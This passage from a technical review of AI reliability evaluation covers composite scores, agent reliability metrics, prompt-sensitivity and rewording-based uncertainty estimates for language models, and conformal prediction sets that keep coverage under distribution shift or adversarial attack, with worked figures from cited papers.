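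The published figures also contain errors, some of which affect the tiers. Mistral-7B's three scores average 0.58, which is in the lowest tier, but its printed total is 0.63, which is in the middle tier. Falcon-7B's scores average 0.31, not the printed 0.52. Mistral-8x22B, the only model in the top tier, has a printed calibration score of 0.91, but the formula gives about 0.60, because its best ECE after correction is 0.025 and the worst ECE of any model is 0.062. That would lower its total from 0.81 to 0.70, and no model would qualify for minimal supervision.

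Salla and colleagues report that changing the weights preserved the order of the top three and bottom three models. This is weak evidence that the composite is sound, because the three scores rank these ten models in similar orders. Almost any weights would produce a similar ranking, as would most of the scores on their own.

### Profiles for agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. Agents can do damage as well as give wrong answers, which makes averaging riskier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions from fields like aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It measures them with twelve metrics on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

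The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Three of the main formulas are:

- outcome consistency on one task = (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed
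- robustness = accuracy with the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1
- predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure

An agent that succeeds in three of five runs has a consistency of only 0.04 on that task, while one that always fails has a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that solves the same one task in 20 every time, in the same way, and correctly predicts which one it can solve would get a perfect overall score. Readers therefore need to consider the score alongside accuracy.

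The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, which is treated as a separate hard constraint. If an agent causes severe harm in 1% of tasks, its safety score is still 0.99. Including that score in an average of all four dimensions would lower the average by only 0.0025 compared with a perfect safety score, and a three-point gain in the score for coping with failed tools would cancel that out. Even the separate safety score obscures some of the risk, since severe harm in 1% of tasks counts the same as minor harm in 4%.

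Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, and it barely improved on GAIA. The separate metrics are more informative. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but they varied a lot in how well they handled reworded instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to tell successes from failures on GAIA did not improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

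The predictability score can hide an agent's inability to identify which tasks a person should check. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence. Its predictability is 0.67. If it instead reports 60% every time, its predictability rises to 0.76, but it still gives every task the same confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. They did not test adversarial attacks, so a high robustness score in their evaluation is not evidence that an agent can resist deliberate manipulation.

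*ReliabilityBench* (2026) also separates consistency, robustness to rewording and tolerance of tool failures, and stresses that these interact. An agent might handle a reworded request or a failed tool but not both at once. A profile of scores from separate tests would miss this failure, as would an average of those scores.

### How much a profile depends on the test

A profile still averages over questions, prompts and datasets, and those averages can also mislead. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 15 small open language models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. Separating the instruction from the text lowered accuracy for all five of their main models by 6 to 47 percentage points on two sentence-classification benchmarks, but made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks.

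Mistral-7B's best and worst prompts scored 50 points apart on a sentiment benchmark and about 1 point apart on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Its average gap over the five benchmarks was 25 points, which is far from both. Larger models were not reliably more robust to changes in the prompt.

The calibration score depended just as much on how confidence was measured. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.085 when confidence was taken from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, and 0.625 when it was asked to state its confidence. Corso and colleagues' formula would convert these to calibration scores of 0.83 and −0.25, and the second is outside the intended range of 0 to 1.

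With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure for fewer than 5% of its answers on three benchmarks. Averaging over prompts would hide this, because the rate would look like a moderate 60% to 70%. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore recommend a "deployment-readiness profile" that lists the prompts, the definition of calibration and the scoring method along with the results.

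In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask only for a calibration score next to the main performance metric. Most benchmarks already provide the confidence scores and correctness judgments this requires, so researchers could start reporting it immediately. But two scores from one test set would not show how either changes under distribution shift or adversarial attack.

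### Official requirements

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also treats these properties separately. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph covers resilience to errors and faults, and another covers adversarial examples as part of cybersecurity. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no numerical thresholds or combined score.

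The rules for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the technical standards that could specify how to measure these properties are still being developed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its voluntary risk framework, which it is revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy and robustness separately, says they can conflict, and puts adversarial examples under security. It leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is closer to taking the lowest score than to averaging the scores. Neither text mentions calibration, so a developer could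 report accuracy and robustness in detail without showing whether the system's confidence helps anyone decide when to defer.

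## Comparing a language model's sensitivity with its uncertainty

Language models are sensitive to wording, so one can test an answer by asking the same question in several forms and measuring how much the answers differ. Researchers combine this instability with the uncertainty the model expresses in two ways. Some add the two, treating changing answers as further evidence of uncertainty. Others subtract the expressed uncertainty from the instability and treat a large remainder as a warning that the model is too confident. An unstable answer can therefore look risky by the first method but safe by the second if the model also expresses high uncertainty about it.

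### Instability as a sign of uncertainty

Altering inputs in this way started with images. ODIN, a 2017 method for image classifiers, changes each image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. Confidence tends to rise more for images that resemble the training data than for images that don't, which makes the two kinds easier to tell apart.

For language models, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, used rewording to catch confident mistakes. In their example, they asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is older, but GPT-3 answered "no" with a likelihood of 92%. Repeating the question in the same words would mostly have produced "no" again. Two of four rewordings produced "yes", so the method gives the original answer a confidence of only 50%. In general,

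confidence = Σ wᵢ × s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where y₀ is the original answer, yᵢ is the answer to rewording i, and s is how similar the two answers are. The weight wᵢ is the similarity between the rewording and the original question, so rewordings that stray further count less.

On four question-answering datasets and five models, this method reduced expected calibration error by about half on average compared with earlier methods. The benefit levelled off at around five rewordings. But Gao and colleagues also let the method raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random and so lowers confidence on every question. Like temperature scaling, this can improve calibration without helping to identify which answers are wrong.

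Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Mapping from Meaning*, holding the temperature and the number of answers fixed and varying only how many wordings of the question the answers came from. They measured uncertainty as the spread of the answers' meanings. With GPT-3.5 on 1,000 trivia questions, six answers to one wording gave an AUROC for ranking errors of 0.790, while one answer to each of six wordings gave 0.849. Twelve answers to a single wording reached only 0.835. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using six wordings raised the AUROC less, from 0.668 to 0.696.

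The benefit of rewording also depended on how the model was trained. Llama 2 has a base version and a chat version, which was trained further on human feedback. With twelve answers per trivia question, using six wordings instead of one raised the chat version's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base version's only from 0.875 to 0.881. The chat version's answers also varied more between wordings. Rewording therefore seems to reverse some of the harm that the further training did to the model's uncertainty estimates, though the base version with one wording still did better than the chat version with six.

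*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rewords each question nine times and compares the pattern of similarity among the questions with the pattern among their answers. A mismatch indicates uncertainty. With GPT-3.5, this measure had the highest AUROC of any method on all five datasets, between 0.695 and 0.788. Its lead over the best existing method was 0.13 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but only 0.01 to 0.05 on the others, and the margin of error on each score was about 0.05. The method also samples several answers to each version of a question. Without this repeated sampling, it scored below the best existing method on four of the five datasets, though on one of them by only 0.001.

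*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models (2026)* says these methods are appealing because resampling mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, and altering the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty. Altering the prompt cannot reveal all epistemic uncertainty, because a model may have learned something false and repeat it however the prompt is worded.

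### Errors that survive rewording

Song and colleagues prove a result that shows both why rewording works and where it fails. Let f be the correct function and g the model's version of it. Suppose one makes small random changes of typical size σ to the input, all in directions that leave f unchanged. Then, approximately,

variance of g / σ² = (slope of g)² × sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the directions in which f and g rise fastest. If the model's output varies while the correct output stays the same, the model has learned the wrong pattern. But as with a large robustness radius, a steady output can still be wrong. If g is always exactly 10 more than f, θ is zero and the variance is zero, yet every output is wrong.

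Many language model errors recur when the model is sampled again. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports drawing ten samples for each confident error by instruction-trained models, and 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same invented answer. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruction-trained ones, hardly better than chance. All the samples used the original wording, so rewording the prompts might still have exposed some of the errors.

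In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) tested whether confident errors are more fragile than confident correct answers. He added small random noise to the numerical representation of yes/no questions and measured how far the internal state of three open models moved. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average movement was 17.11 on 40 questions with confident errors and 16.82 on 40 with confident correct answers, a difference well within chance variation. The other two models showed no clear difference either. However, Okutomi sorted the questions by GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and the three open models may have made errors on different questions. The result is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that confident errors are usually fragile.

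### Subtracting uncertainty from instability

A preprint from April 2026 proposes a score called Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment (SUA) for the second use. For an input x,

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ × H(x)

S is the average change in the model's probabilities when the input is reworded, H is the entropy for the original wording, and λ is the weight given to entropy. A high score means that the answer is unstable even though the entropy is low. The system declines to answer when the score is above a threshold.

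The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one way to measure the change between two lists of probabilities. It has the same formula as the epistemic uncertainty of a two-model ensemble, with two wordings in place of the two models. The table uses it with λ = 1 for a yes/no question and four rewordings. The last column shows an alternative, the entropy of the probabilities averaged over the four rewordings. All values are in bits.

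| Original answer | Answers to the rewordings | S | H | SUA | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% yes | 98% yes twice, 98% no twice | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 55% yes | 55% yes twice, 55% no twice | 0.004 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 98% yes | 98% yes four times | 0 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

The answers in the first two rows flip equally often. SUA flags only the first, where the model's confidence is high, because its confidence in the second is already close to that of a guess. This makes sense when auditing whether a model's uncertainty can be trusted.

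It makes much less sense as a rule for deferral. The hesitant answer, which is nearly a coin flip, has the lowest score of the three, so a system that ranks cases by SUA would defer the steady answer with 98% confidence before it. The preprint recommends combining the score with an ordinary entropy threshold, which would fix this. But the entropy of the average is enough on its own to flag both unstable answers and pass the steady one, and computing it requires only the same rewordings.

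### A bound that does not hold

The preprint's main theorem is supposed to connect the score to risk, meaning expected loss:

worst risk under any allowed rewording ≤ risk for the original wording + L × SUA + κ

Here L limits how fast risk can grow as the probabilities change, and κ allows for models that settle on one reading of an ambiguous input. If the theorem were true, a low score would guarantee that no rewording could make the answer much riskier.

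The proof starts with an upper limit based on the largest change that any rewording can cause. Its last step replaces the largest change with the average change, which is usually smaller and never larger. The same step replaces a subtracted term, a minimum risk implied by the entropy, with λH, which the proof assumes is at least as large. Both replacements can lower the upper limit, and the proof doesn't justify lowering it, so the inequality doesn't follow.

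The theorem is also false, as a simple case shows. Suppose a model predicts a fair coin toss and gives heads and tails 50% each, however the question is worded. Its risk of a wrong guess is always 0.5. S is 0, H is 1 bit, and κ is 0 because the model's probabilities are correct. With L and λ both equal to 1, the theorem limits the worst risk to 0.5 + (0 − 1) = −0.5, which is impossible because risk can't be negative.

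One can still prove a version that uses the largest change and does not adjust for entropy. Even that version would be of little use for judging actual errors, because risk in the proof is calculated from the model's own probabilities. A model that is 98% sure of a wrong answer has a risk of only 2% by this definition. The preprint's guarantee for declining to answer relies on the same faulty inequality.

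### The reported experiments

The preprint does report results and not just a plan for experiments. The researchers trained a model to give similar answers to reworded inputs and to show more entropy where the answers still changed. These are the results for question answering:

| | Ordinary model | With the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy on altered inputs | 61.8% | 73.1% |
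| Expected calibration error | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| Error-ranking AUROC | 0.621 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy when answering 80% of questions | 78.9% | 85.2% |

These improvements are large but hard to attribute to the score, because the model also changes in the second column. For the version without both new parts of the training, the table repeats the ordinary model's figures, so it doesn't show whether SUA finds errors better than entropy in a model without the special training. The baselines also leave out the most obvious competitor, which is pooling the answers to several rewordings as Gao and colleagues and Cox and colleagues do.

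The description of the experiments doesn't name the language model or the datasets, so nobody could use it to repeat them. One worked example also gives a confidence of 98% with an entropy of 0.02, which is impossible because the lowest entropy at that confidence is 0.14 bits, or 0.10 with natural logarithms. Until someone reproduces the results on named models and datasets, they are weak evidence for the score.

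### Stated confidence when the prompt changes

Many users have no access to a model's probabilities and can only ask it how confident it is. Its stated confidence would be most useful if it were lower for answers that change with the question's wording, since such answers are common. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with sampling randomness turned off. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by less than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the rewordings. Gains on some questions cancel losses on others, so overall accuracy does not reflect most of the instability.

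Stated confidence, by contrast, hardly changes when the instruction around a question is varied. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using ten versions of the instruction for each question. Stated confidence typically varied by only 0.01 on science questions and 0.02 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

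This steadiness doesn't show that stated confidence is reliable, because a model that reported 90% for everything would also look perfectly robust in this test. Stated confidence barely differed between answers with different meanings, scoring 0.03 and 0.07 on a measure where a perfect method gets 1, and its calibration error on PopQA was 0.61. Xia and colleagues also measured robustness only across prompts that led to equivalent answers, so the test leaves out the cases where the answer flipped and confidence should fall.

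Rewording the question itself seems to have a larger effect. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that equivalent questions can produce substantially different confidence, even with methods that have formal guarantees. The wording of the request for confidence may matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) tested two versions of the request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting confidence figures. Correlations this high mean that the two versions rank answers similarly, though one could still produce higher figures throughout.

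A model's stated confidence gives some warning that it may abandon an answer under pressure. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes conversations in which models received persuasive messages arguing against their answers. The answers that models later abandoned tended to start with lower confidence, which fell further before the change. However, asking for a confidence score along with the answer made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

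Deliberate attacks are more damaging, as with image classifiers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* reports that altered prompts can seriously distort a model's stated confidence, and that most of the defences tested either failed or made the problem worse.

### When a rewording changes the question

All these methods assume that the rewordings have the same correct answer as the original. If they don't, a changed answer may be right, and the method wrongly penalises the model for it. Even in the Jay-Z example, two of the four rewordings change the question's meaning: one asks whether it is "possible" that he will turn 60 first, and another whether it is "likely". The answer should be "yes" in each case, but "Is rain possible tomorrow?" and "Will it rain tomorrow?" can easily have different answers.

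Automatic checks catch only some of these changes. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) reports that over 99% of altered prompts on one dataset followed logically from the original. That check doesn't test whether the original also follows from the altered prompt, so it would pass a prompt that had lost an important detail. For example, "the patient is a woman" follows from "the patient is a pregnant woman", but the right drug may be different for the two descriptions.

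Faghih and colleagues were stricter and required each version to follow from the other. They also had a language model check that both asked for the same information. When people judged about 1,250 pairs, agreement that the two questions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. This is good for a single pair, but the errors add up when a method uses many rewordings. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning, independently of each other, then 23% of questions have at least one bad rewording out of five, and 37% at least one out of nine.

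Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to rewordings that are less similar to the original, as do Song and colleagues. This won't always help, because adding the word "not" can reverse a question's meaning while leaving the text almost unchanged. If all the rewordings are very cautious, they may be too close to the original to reveal any instability.

Rewording can also hide uncertainty. "Who won the US Open?" could be about tennis or golf. If the model that rewords the question makes every version about tennis, the answers will agree. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) tested this on one model by comparing rewordings from a language model with simpler alterations that don't depend on understanding the text. The AUROC for recognising ambiguous questions was 0.708 with the simple alterations and 0.637 with the language model's rewordings. The rewordings also lowered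 measured uncertainty below its level without any alteration.

If the answers disagree, the user still has to find out why. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out that a single uncertainty score for the output cannot distinguish an ambiguous question from a model's mistake, and proposes tracing the uncertainty to particular words in the input. An ambiguous question should go back to the person who asked it, while a clear question with unstable answers should go to someone who knows the subject.

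## Prediction sets that keep their guarantee under shift or attack

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a stated probability, called its coverage. The set usually contains more answers when the model is more uncertain about a case. This guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to calibrate the method. Making the sets larger can preserve the guarantee under a limited distribution shift or attack.

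### How conformal prediction works

The method needs a trained model and n labelled cases that the model has not learned from. To get a coverage of at least 1 − α:

1. Score each held-out case, for example with one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
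3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and include those at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine held-out patients have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.75, and each set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. In the earlier example, the patient with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a set of two diagnoses, and the patient with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gets a set of one.

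If a new patient comes from the same population, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, which gives the guarantee, and ties can only raise the coverage. This argument doesn't depend on the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though the sets will be larger.

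### A shift of limited size

The counting argument fails when new patients come from a different population. Coverage can then fall by at most the total variation distance ρ, the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the two populations. This limit applies because a set missing the true answer is one such event. If ρ is 0.04, sets calibrated for 94% coverage still have at least 90%. With 100 held-out cases, calibrating for 94% instead of 90% means using the 95th score as the threshold instead of the 91st.

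Coverage can fall by the full ρ. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical scans, 90% of flagged nodules were malignant at one and 30% at the other. If the sets for these nodules contain only "malignant", coverage falls from 90% to 30%, a drop equal to the distance of 0.6 between the two populations.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that this protection ends once ρ, the share of cases the shift could replace, reaches α, the allowed error rate, because no finite threshold is then safe. At a 90% coverage target, if a shift could replace a tenth of the cases, every prediction set must include every possible answer to keep the guarantee.

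### Weighting the held-out cases

A user who knows how the inputs have changed can do better. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) weights each held-out case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such an input is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases.

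In the earlier example, an old type of scanner produces 1% of the images at one hospital and 10% at another, with no other difference. Images from the old scanner get a weight of 10, and the rest get 0.9/0.99 = 0.909. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 held-out cases come from the old scanner, and that 100 cases score above the ordinary threshold, eight from the old scanner and 92 others. Their total weight is 8 × 10 + 92 × 0.909 = 164 out of 1,000, so coverage at the second hospital would be only about 84%. Weighting raises the threshold until only 10% of the weight is above it. The total variation distance is 0.09, so a user who knew only that number would have to calibrate at 99% to guarantee 90% coverage.

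The new case's own weight also counts, as if its score were infinitely high. In this example, a new image of a kind that had become 112 times as common would have more than a tenth of the total weight, so its prediction set would include every answer.

Even when the ratios are exactly right, weighting reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage more variable (*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, 2024). A common estimate of that size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 550 for these 1,000 cases. Cruder estimates can be far too low. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) has an example in which one small group becomes 21 times as common and little else changes. Any bound that depends on the largest ratio then effectively divides the size of the held-out set by 21.

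Users can estimate the ratios from unlabelled inputs, which makes the method practical at a new hospital. But the held-out data must contain every kind of input that occurs there, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states, because weighting cannot correct for a scanner that is absent from those data. The method also assumes that the chance of each answer given the input stays the same. This assumption fails for the two hospitals with identical scans, where every ratio is 1, so weighting changes nothing and coverage still falls to 30%.

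*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) applies the same weighting strategy when the frequency of each answer changes but cases with that answer look the same as before. The weights then depend on the answer, and computing them requires knowing or estimating the new frequencies.

### Guarding against every nearby distribution

If the user doesn't know what has changed, the sets can guard against every distribution within some distance of the old one. Researchers call this collection a ball. Aolaritei and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind by Cauchois and colleagues, which can use the chi-squared distance. With a chi-squared limit of c, a probability m of missing the true answer can rise to at most

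m + √(c × m × (1 − m))

Guaranteeing 90% coverage requires calibrating at about 94.5% for c = 0.04 and about 99.2% for c = 1. With enough held-out cases, a set never has to include everything to protect against shifts in this ball, because the ball limits how much more common rare events can become. However, it excludes any shift that introduces something entirely new, such as a scanner the old hospital never used.

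The Lévy-Prokhorov ball of Aolaritei and colleagues allows such shifts. Up to a share ρ of the cases can turn into anything at all, and the score of each remaining case can move by up to ε. The worst distribution in the ball then requires

threshold = (score at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε

Suppose the score is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives an answer, and the score at the 94% level is 1.9. With ρ = 0.04 and ε = 0.3, the threshold for 90% coverage is 2.2, so sets include every answer with probability at least 0.11 instead of 0.15. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same formula to safe planning.

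In tests on handwritten digits and ImageNet, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to every pixel and changed 1% to 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as these changes grew. Both the new method and the chi-squared method kept the intended 90% coverage. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the new method's sets were much smaller on the digits.

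These results are a weaker test of the guarantee than they seem. Choosing ε requires a limit on how fast the score changes with the image, and the estimated limit was too loose to be useful. Aolaritei and colleagues instead used a limit of 2 because it was enough to keep coverage valid. They also tuned the chi-squared method's radius by trial, separately for each noise level.

Aolaritei and colleagues also tested their method on real wildlife photographs from new cameras. The smallest sets with 90% coverage contained about seven of 182 possible classes. But they chose ρ and ε by computing coverage on labelled photographs from those cameras, and a user with those labels could recalibrate on them instead. They acknowledge that tools for estimating ρ and ε would be very useful.

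### Raising the threshold against an attack

An attacker may change every input by a limited amount in the most harmful direction. Gendler and colleagues (2022) adapted conformal prediction to this case with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) explains the method and a gap in its guarantee.

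The method averages each answer's score over noisy copies of the input, then applies the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ to the average. Noise with standard deviation σ limits the slope of the result to 1/σ, as it did for the smoothed votes described earlier. An attack of size δ can therefore raise the true answer's score by at most δ/σ. The method adds this amount to the calibrated threshold τ and includes an answer if

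Φ⁻¹(average score) ≤ τ + δ/σ

If the ordinary set for the original image contains the true answer, the enlarged set for the attacked image must contain it too. The enlarged sets' coverage under attack is therefore at least as high as the ordinary sets' coverage on original images.

For example, if δ is 0.125 and σ is 0.25, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the inverse-normal scale. An original threshold of 0.75 for the average score is 0.674 on that scale. Adding 0.5 gives 1.174, which converts back to an average score of 0.88. The prediction sets then include every answer with an average probability of at least 0.12, instead of 0.25.

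This has the same form as the Lévy-Prokhorov threshold with ρ = 0 and ε = δ/σ. One could therefore guard against a shift and an attack together by calibrating at 94% and then adding δ/σ to the threshold. The sets would keep 90% coverage even if up to 4% of cases were replaced and an attacker altered every image by up to δ.

### The gap between theory and practice

The guarantee requires the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can only average a finite number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues did not allow for the resulting error, so their theorem didn't cover the sets they computed, although those sets worked well in tests.

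Yan and colleagues explain why bounding the error for every held-out case is an impractical repair, even though the threshold depends on all of them. With 10,000 held-out cases and 99.9% certainty about each bound, the chance that all the bounds hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

They instead treat the estimated average itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores as long as every case gets its score in the same way, so calibration needs no error bound. Only the new case does, once for the original image and once for the attacked one. For N copies and a failure probability of β, the allowance for each is

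b = √(−ln β / 2N)

With β = 0.001 and the 256 copies used in the paper, b is 0.116. Adding this error allowance raises the earlier threshold from 0.75 to 0.866. The allowance for the attack raises it to 0.946, and the second error allowance raises it to 1.06. No score can exceed 1, so every set includes every answer. In the experiments, the repaired method also returned all ten classes on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

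To get useful sets, Yan and colleagues first transform the scores. They rank each score among 500 additional labelled cases, then apply a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 90% point. This pushes most scores close to 0 or 1 and leaves few near the threshold, so raising the threshold adds fewer extra answers. On CIFAR-10, the average set shrank from 10 classes to 2.29 for attacks of size 0.125. On CIFAR-100, it shrank to 26.1, or 18.3 when they also trained the network for this purpose. On ImageNet, the transformation and a tighter error bound reduced it to 59 for attacks of size 0.25. Using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average further, from 2.29 to 1.82, but required more computation.

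### Verified bounds instead of noise

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses no noise, relying instead on software that computes upper and lower limits on a network's output over all permitted changes to an input. One version of the method applies the software to each new image and includes an answer if any permitted change could bring its score below the threshold. The other applies the software to the held-out images and calibrates on their worst possible scores, so new images need no extra computation.

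They compared these with existing methods on attacked images, aiming for 90% coverage. The attacks were of size 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Each cell gives the coverage and the average set size.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Smoothing with error allowance | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
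| The same with transformed scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verified for each new image | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| Verified during calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

The attacks lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by only one or two percentage points. Verified sets were two to three times as large on CIFAR-10 and had coverage far above the target. Calibrating the ordinary method to a slightly higher coverage level would probably have reached the target under these attacks with smaller sets than the verified ones, but it would not guarantee coverage against a more effective attack with the same perturbation size.

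The guarantee made more difference when Jeary and colleagues predicted total rewards in simulated games. Under the largest attacks on one game, the ordinary method's coverage fell to 74.5%. The two verified methods had coverage of 98.5% and 96.6%, but their intervals were about 75% and 65% wider.

On CIFAR-10, transformed scores gave much larger prediction sets in Jeary and colleagues' tests than in Yan and colleagues' own, averaging 8.4 classes instead of 2.29, even though the attacks were only a quarter as large. One likely reason is that Yan and colleagues used a network trained on noisy images, while Jeary and colleagues did not. The result also depended heavily on which images were used to rank the scores, and many random splits still gave sets of all ten classes. Set sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the networks match.

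Verification also scales badly to larger networks. It took about half a second per image on CIFAR-10 and seven seconds on CIFAR-100, which required a larger network. For very large networks, exact methods take too long, and faster ones give limits too loose to be useful.

### Smaller sets with fewer noisy copies

Later smoothing methods produced smaller sets by using more of the information in the noisy copies. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the whole distribution of scores across the copies instead of only their average, which gives a tighter limit on an attack's effect.

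*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) only counts how many noisy copies of an image pass a cut-off. For example, the method might include an answer if at least 60% of the copies pass. To allow for an attack of size 0.25 with σ = 0.5, it lowers the required share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.25/0.5), or 40%. The same calculation works for every image. The error in a share is also easier to bound than the error in an average, so about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10.

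Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a single noisy copy of each image and calibrate at a higher level, as one would for a distribution shift. For 90% coverage under attack, the level is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + δ/σ)

With δ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this is 96.3%.

All three methods have results on CIFAR-10 for the same kind of noise-trained network, with σ = 0.5 and a 90% coverage target. The table gives the average set size, with coverage on ordinary images in brackets. The first two methods used 2,000 copies per image.

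| Attack size | Whole distribution of scores | Share of copies | One copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.77 (95.7%) | 2.43 (94.3%) | 2.68 (92.1%) |
| 0.25 | 3.27 (97.4%) | 2.84 (96.2%) | 3.74 (96.6%) |
| 0.50 | 4.22 (98.7%) | 3.52 (98.0%) | 5.30 (99.0%) |
| 0.75 | 5.71 (99.6%) | 4.29 (98.7%) | 10 (100%) |

Counting copies gave the smallest sets throughout. Using one copy was competitive for small attacks but useless for the largest, where the formula requires a level of 99.7%. With only about 205 held-out images, that level corresponds to a rank beyond the last score.

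The best amount of noise depends on the size of the attack. With σ = 0.25, the share method's sets were smaller for attacks of 0.06, at 1.84 classes, but contained all ten classes for attacks of 0.75. Users therefore have to decide how large an attack to expect before choosing the noise, and preferably before training the network.

With a large network on ImageNet, processing 5,000 images took under three minutes using the single copy, compared with almost six hours using the 128 copies that the share method needs for sets of similar size. But the guarantee is weaker, because it averages over the noise as well as over the images. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. The set for any one image also varies more from run to run.

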